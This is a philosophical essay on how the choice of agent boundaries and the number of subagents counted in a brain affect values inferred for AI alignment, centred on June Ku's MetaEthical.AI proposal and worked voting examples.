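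An observer can draw the boundary of a person with a walking stick to include the stick or leave it out. Whether the person is the source of an action depends on which causes the observer puts in the model, as Kenton and colleagues also found. Goals are too easy to attribute, since one can say that a rock wants to roll downhill, or that a broken thermostat stuck on 20 degrees wants the room to be at 20 degrees. The observer therefore needs some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Whether something adapts also depends on the observer's definition. A machine that follows a fixed rule and gives different outputs for different inputs adapts if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule does.

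On this view, the dieter contains a night agent relative to one frame and a food agent relative to another, and neither frame is mistaken. This is an odd result for a definition whose inventors held that real agents must draw their own borders. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but having to choose a frame doesn't make the choice arbitrary. A mapmaker has to choose a scale, and some scales are useless for finding a house. Similarly, a frame in which a rock has goals is worse than one in which it doesn't, because the goals add nothing to what we can already predict from gravity.

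Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical, that they haven't defined frames mathematically, and that they don't know which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. One candidate they mention is how well a frame helps to predict or explain behaviour. Applying that criterion would again mean comparing descriptions, as with two frames that differ by 3 bits.

The comparison with physics is also limited, because nobody has a rule for converting what the night agent wants into what the food agent wants. Physics has such rules for motion. A passenger on a train is still relative to her seat and moving relative to the track, but anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one description into the other, and physicists can say which quantities are the same in both.

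## How does the number of agents change the values read off a brain?

The lack of such a rule matters most to someone who wants to learn a person's values by examining her brain. June Ku's project MetaEthical.AI is a detailed proposal for doing this. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019), Ku tries to define a goal for an advanced AI system precisely enough to write it as a computer program. The AI would work out each person's values from a model of her brain and then combine everyone's values into one goal.

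Nobody could run the program, because Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. Its purpose is to specify exactly what a person's values are, so that engineers would know what a practical system should approximate. The code is also a prototype. When Ku described it, about 42 per cent of its procedures had automated tests, and these were generally the easier ones.

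### From a brain to a utility function

Ku starts by looking for the brain's decision algorithm, a description of the brain as a procedure that turns beliefs, goals and inputs into choices. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* lists the requirements for a good one. The algorithm has to match how the brain works, which means that there must be a way of translating brain states into states of the algorithm. Leaving out inputs, and writing f for the translation, T for one step of the brain and A for one step of the algorithm, the requirement is roughly that for every brain state b,

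f(T(b)) = A(f(b))

Suppose the dieter's brain is in a state that translates as "wants cake and believes her friend has the key". Running the algorithm from that state might produce a decision to ring the friend. If we let her neurons carry on and then translate the state they reach, we should get the same decision. Ku considers the brain's responses to all possible inputs, so nobody can meet this requirement by labelling one run of events afterwards, as Searle did with his wall.

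The algorithm should also compress the brain's behaviour, describing it in far less space than a list of what every state leads to. Its beliefs should be coherent, so that it doesn't assign a probability of 70 per cent to rain and 50 per cent to dry weather. It should be instrumentally rational, choosing what serves its preferences. Finally, it should be ambitious, explaining as much of the brain as possible. Ku describes part of this as maximising charity, or interpreting people so that they make sense, which supplies the kind of assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said could not come from observation.

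The algorithm includes higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to value or how to decide. Ku uses these to work out the brain's rational utility function, the one it would reach if it made better decisions by its own standards and its values weren't distorted for unrelated reasons. Ku first tried to extract those standards and apply them directly, but came to think brains were too messy for that. The later version simulates every way the brain might continue from its present state and combines the resulting utility functions. A continuation gets more weight if it is likely, follows the brain's own standards well, and hasn't changed its values for unrelated reasons.

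Take Schelling's saver, who put his Christmas money out of his own reach. In one continuation he thinks carefully about his old age, and in another he carries on much as before. Suppose that we multiply the three scores, with these invented numbers:

| | Follows his standards | Still his values | Likelihood | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks about old age | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.144 |
| Carries on as before | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.135 |

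The more thoughtful continuation counts for slightly more, although it is less likely.

The last step combines the utility functions of all the brains. Ku first replaces the concepts in each brain with the things they refer to, so that different people's preferences concern the same world. Ku then uses a social welfare function, a rule for turning many people's preferences into one ranking, to find something like their centre of gravity.

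### One algorithm for each brain

Ku's design assigns one decision algorithm to each brain. The summary defines a brain's algorithm as "the one that best satisfies" the requirements, and Ku told a reader that the code associates each brain with an instance of a decision algorithm. The summary has no rule for a tie, or for dividing a brain between two algorithms. A brain can have many continuations, but they are possible futures of one decision-maker rather than coexisting agents.

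It is hard to meet all the requirements at once when a brain is in conflict, though this is an inference from the requirements and not Ku's own claim. If the dieter has one algorithm with one fixed set of preferences, she acts against them either when she locks the cupboard or when she rings for the key. If we divide her into a morning agent and a night agent, each could be perfectly rational. The requirements of coherence and rationality therefore favour treating each conflict as a sign of another agent. In the extreme case, every choice she regretted would belong to a new agent that wanted exactly that choice.

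The compression criterion counts against adding agents because each new agent needs its own description. The ambition criterion does too, at least if each algorithm has to explain as much of the brain as it can, since an agent that accounts only for eating one slice of cake explains very little.

Suppose that describing the dieter as one agent takes 400 bits and describing her as two takes 650, and that both descriptions account for her behaviour equally well. The single agent acts irrationally on 40 evenings, while the two agents never do. If we treat each irrational evening as costing *c* bits, the totals are

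one agent: 400 + 40*c*

two agents: 650

One agent is better if *c* is less than 6.25, and two are better if it is more. Nothing in the dieter's brain determines *c*. In the summary, Ku lists the requirements but doesn't say how much compression a given gain in rationality is worth.

Since Ku allows only one algorithm, the dieter can't be treated as two agents, but the conflict remains. The algorithm could include the craving and be less rational, or describe only the planning and treat the craving as interference from the rest of the brain. Ambition favours including the craving, and rationality favours leaving it out. If it is left out, the dieter's desire for cake might not count among her values, except where her planning takes account of it.

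### A saver who outvotes himself

Suppose we drop the rule of one algorithm per brain and let every subagent vote. The saver has a planning system, which values saving at 1 and spending at 0, and an appetite system, which values saving at 0 and spending at 0.8. With equal weights, saving wins 1 to 0.8.

Now suppose a neuroscientist decides that the appetite system is really two agents with the same preferences. Perhaps one responds to shop windows and the other to advertisements. The totals become

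saving: 1 + 0 + 0 = 1

spending: 0 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6

Spending now outranks saving, although no neuron has changed and the saver will behave exactly as before. If a colleague then counted the planning system as two agents, saving would lead again, by 2 to 1.6. In general, with *p* planning agents and *a* appetite agents, saving wins only if *p* is greater than 0.8*a*.

The number of agents counted in one person's brain can also affect other people. Suppose the saver and his sister share some money, and she is a single agent who values saving at 1 and spending at 0. If his appetite counts as three agents, spending beats saving by 2.4 to 2, so his appetite overrides her preference.

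This example assumes that 1 and 0.8 are on the same scale. As Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* explains, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet four conditions, a utility function represents them, but only up to a positive affine transformation. Multiplying all its values by the same positive number, or adding the same number to them all, leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. So we could double the appetite system's values to 0 and 1.6, and spending would win without any new agents. Doubling an agent's scale has the same effect on the total as splitting it in two.

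We could instead rescale every agent's values to run from 0 to 1. Saving and spending would then tie at 1 each, and dividing the appetite system in two would put spending ahead 2 to 1. Rescaling removes the effect of each agent's original scale but makes the result depend even more on the number of agents.

Using rankings instead of numbers doesn't help either. Ku's first version used only people's rankings of outcomes. With one planner and one appetite, the two rankings cancel out, and with two appetites, the majority prefers spending. A reader pointed out that rankings of outcomes don't show whether a middling outcome is better than an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed and planned to have people rank lotteries instead. The reader added that treating two outcomes as one can change how far apart people's rankings are. The compromise therefore depends on how finely we divide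 both the outcomes and the brain.

### Sharing one vote between the parts

An obvious fix is to split a divided system's original weight among its parts. If the appetite system had a weight of 1, each of its two agents gets 0.5, and spending scores 0.8 again. Lee and colleagues' logarithmic pools also stay the same when identical members share one member's weight. Ku's combination of continuations does too, if weights are proportional to likelihood. Dividing the thoughtful continuation into two versions, each half as likely, gives two weights of 0.072, which add up to the original 0.144.

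This works only if we know which system was divided. Call the two appetite agents A and B, and suppose the saver as a whole has a weight of 1. If the first division is between planning and appetite, planning gets 0.5 and A and B get 0.25 each:

saving: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

spending: 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4

But perhaps planning and A are active by day and B by night. Someone might then divide the saver into a day system and a night system first, and divide the day system afterwards. Planning and A get 0.25 each, and B gets 0.5:

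saving: 0.25 × 1 = 0.25

spending: 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6

Both researchers end up with the same three agents and share the weight fairly at every step, but they disagree about what the saver values. The repair therefore works only if there is a correct order of division, with smaller agents nested inside larger ones. A brain might have no such order. For example, we could group the dieter's four circuits by time of day or by subject.

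Another approach is to count identical preferences only once. Two appetite agents with exactly the same preferences would then share one vote, but so would two people with the same preferences, which seems unfair to the people. Even a slight difference in how much the two agents liked shoes would also be enough to give each its own vote.

### Weighting by influence

We could instead weight each agent by its influence on what the person does. If the appetite system controls 60 per cent of the saver's decisions about money, it gets a weight of 0.6 and planning gets 0.4. Spending then wins by 0.48 to 0.4. Dividing the appetite system in two makes no difference if each half controls 30 per cent of the decisions.

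But influence is harder to divide when agents can substitute for each other. Suppose either appetite agent could send the saver to the shops without the other. If a researcher disabled one, the saver would shop as much as before, so each agent would seem to have no influence, although disabling both would keep him at home. A better method, borrowed from game theory, is to imagine adding the agents one at a time and average what each contributes over every possible order. Each appetite agent then gets half the credit.

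Weighting by influence can bring back the original problem. Suppose the saver makes a purchase only if every agent agrees to it. With one planner and one appetite, each gets half the influence, and saving wins by 0.5 to 0.4. If we count two appetite agents, each of the three gets a third, and spending wins by 0.53 to 0.33. So the method presupposes that we know where the agents' borders are and that each agent's effects are separate enough to add up.

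It is also doubtful that influence deserves weight. A heroin addict's craving may control most of what he does, and he may want help for that reason. Influence also depends on circumstances. When the dieter gives her friend the key, her craving has less effect on what she eats, so under this rule it would count less as part of her values.

### Letting the person decide

Suppose the saver thinks over how much his wish to spend should count, and decides to give spending half the weight his appetite gives it. Saving then wins by 1 to 0.4, however many agents share the appetite, because he has weighed the spending itself rather than the votes for it. This is closest to Ku's own approach, which relies on higher-order preferences. Ku officially takes no position on what these preferences are in humans, but suspects they amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their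 principles and their judgements about cases until they fit together.

This repair assumes that the reflective preferences belong to the whole person, but they may belong to only one of the agents. If the saver reflects mainly when he is calm and planning his finances, asking him how much his appetite should count is like asking one side in a lawsuit to decide the case. He might answer differently in a shop. If both systems can reflect, there may be two sets of higher-order preferences, and we would need a way to combine those too.

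The same difficulty affects Ku's idea of a distortion. A reader objected that one person's bias may be another person's taste, and that much of what makes people unique lies in their distortions. Ku replied that a distortion is a change in values that doesn't come from satisfying higher-order criteria, so something unusual or even irrational isn't necessarily a distortion. Ku also expects people's criteria to differ somewhat, and notes that even a shared criterion could depend on each person's present state.

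This answers the objection if the saver has one set of criteria. But suppose a week of window-shopping makes him care more about clothes. This change is probably a distortion by the planning system's criteria. If the appetite system is an agent with its own criteria, the same change might be a considered improvement in its taste. Whether his values have been distorted would then depend on which agent's criteria we apply.

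### Only people get a vote

Many people will object that these calculations should not give votes to parts of a brain at all. On this view, only the saver's values count. His appetite matters only because it causes some of his choices and feelings and because he may care about satisfying it. A doctor treating him should find out how strong his appetite is, as she would find out his blood pressure, without considering what the appetite would prefer.

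Baum and Slavkovik distinguish moral aggregation, which researchers in machine ethics use to combine values and deal with uncertainty, from social aggregation, which researchers on value alignment use to handle differences in what people value. The person-only view treats the saver's wish to spend as a consideration for him to weigh rather than as a member of society with whom he has to compromise. Finding that two circuits produce a consideration doesn't give it more weight.

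This view is reasonable because giving someone a vote makes sense if things can go better or worse for them, and being an agent doesn't guarantee that. Few people think a bacterium should get a vote. If a circuit in the saver's brain is an agent only in the way a bacterium is, it is hard to see what we would owe it.

The person-only view still needs a count of persons. *Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI* considers giving every person a vote on ethics, and raises the questions of how to define a person and what to do if people want different things depending on how someone asks them. The count is easy for most people, but a split-brain patient might give one answer aloud and another with her left hand. Schechter thinks she is one person with two agents, so she gets one vote on the person-only view, and we would still have to decide which answer was hers.

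Ku's program comes close to the person-only view because it gives each brain one utility function. But it doesn't determine how many brains there are, because the user has to supply a set of brain models. The conjoined Hogan twins would get one utility function or two, depending on whether the user entered them as one brain or two.

A more basic difficulty is that a person may have no values apart from those of her parts. Schelling's troubled traveller had nobody inside him to decide between his wishes. If the saver is like that, we can't set aside the values of his planning and his appetite and use his own instead, because he has no further ranking.

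*Desire homuncularism*, an abstract for a conference talk, defends a general version of this idea. It develops Dennett's 2017 suggestion that genuine minds need parts with simpler forms of caring and agency. The talk contrasts a stereotypical corporation, which still aims to maximise profit after replacing an employee, with a club of volunteers, whose goals change when a member joins or leaves because those goals come from what its members want. According to the talk, a genuine mind is like the club in that its parts make up its goals rather than merely serving them.

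Whether this is right may depend on the desire. If a treatment removed a smoker's craving for cigarettes, we would probably say that the craving had been an obstacle to his values and that he could now pursue what he had always wanted. If it removed his love of music, he would want different things, because that love was one of his values.

Even if the saver's appetite is a member of the club, it doesn't follow that it should have a vote alongside other people. His parts could together make up his values, and he could have one vote like everybody else. But there would still have to be a rule for combining the parts. The talk locates a club's goals on the Pareto frontier, the set of options that can't be improved for one member without making another worse off. Counting the appetite twice doesn't change the frontier, because a second agent with the same preferences is made worse off by the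 same changes as the first. Saving and spending are both on the frontier, since moving from either to the other makes some member worse off, so the frontier doesn't settle how to combine the parts.
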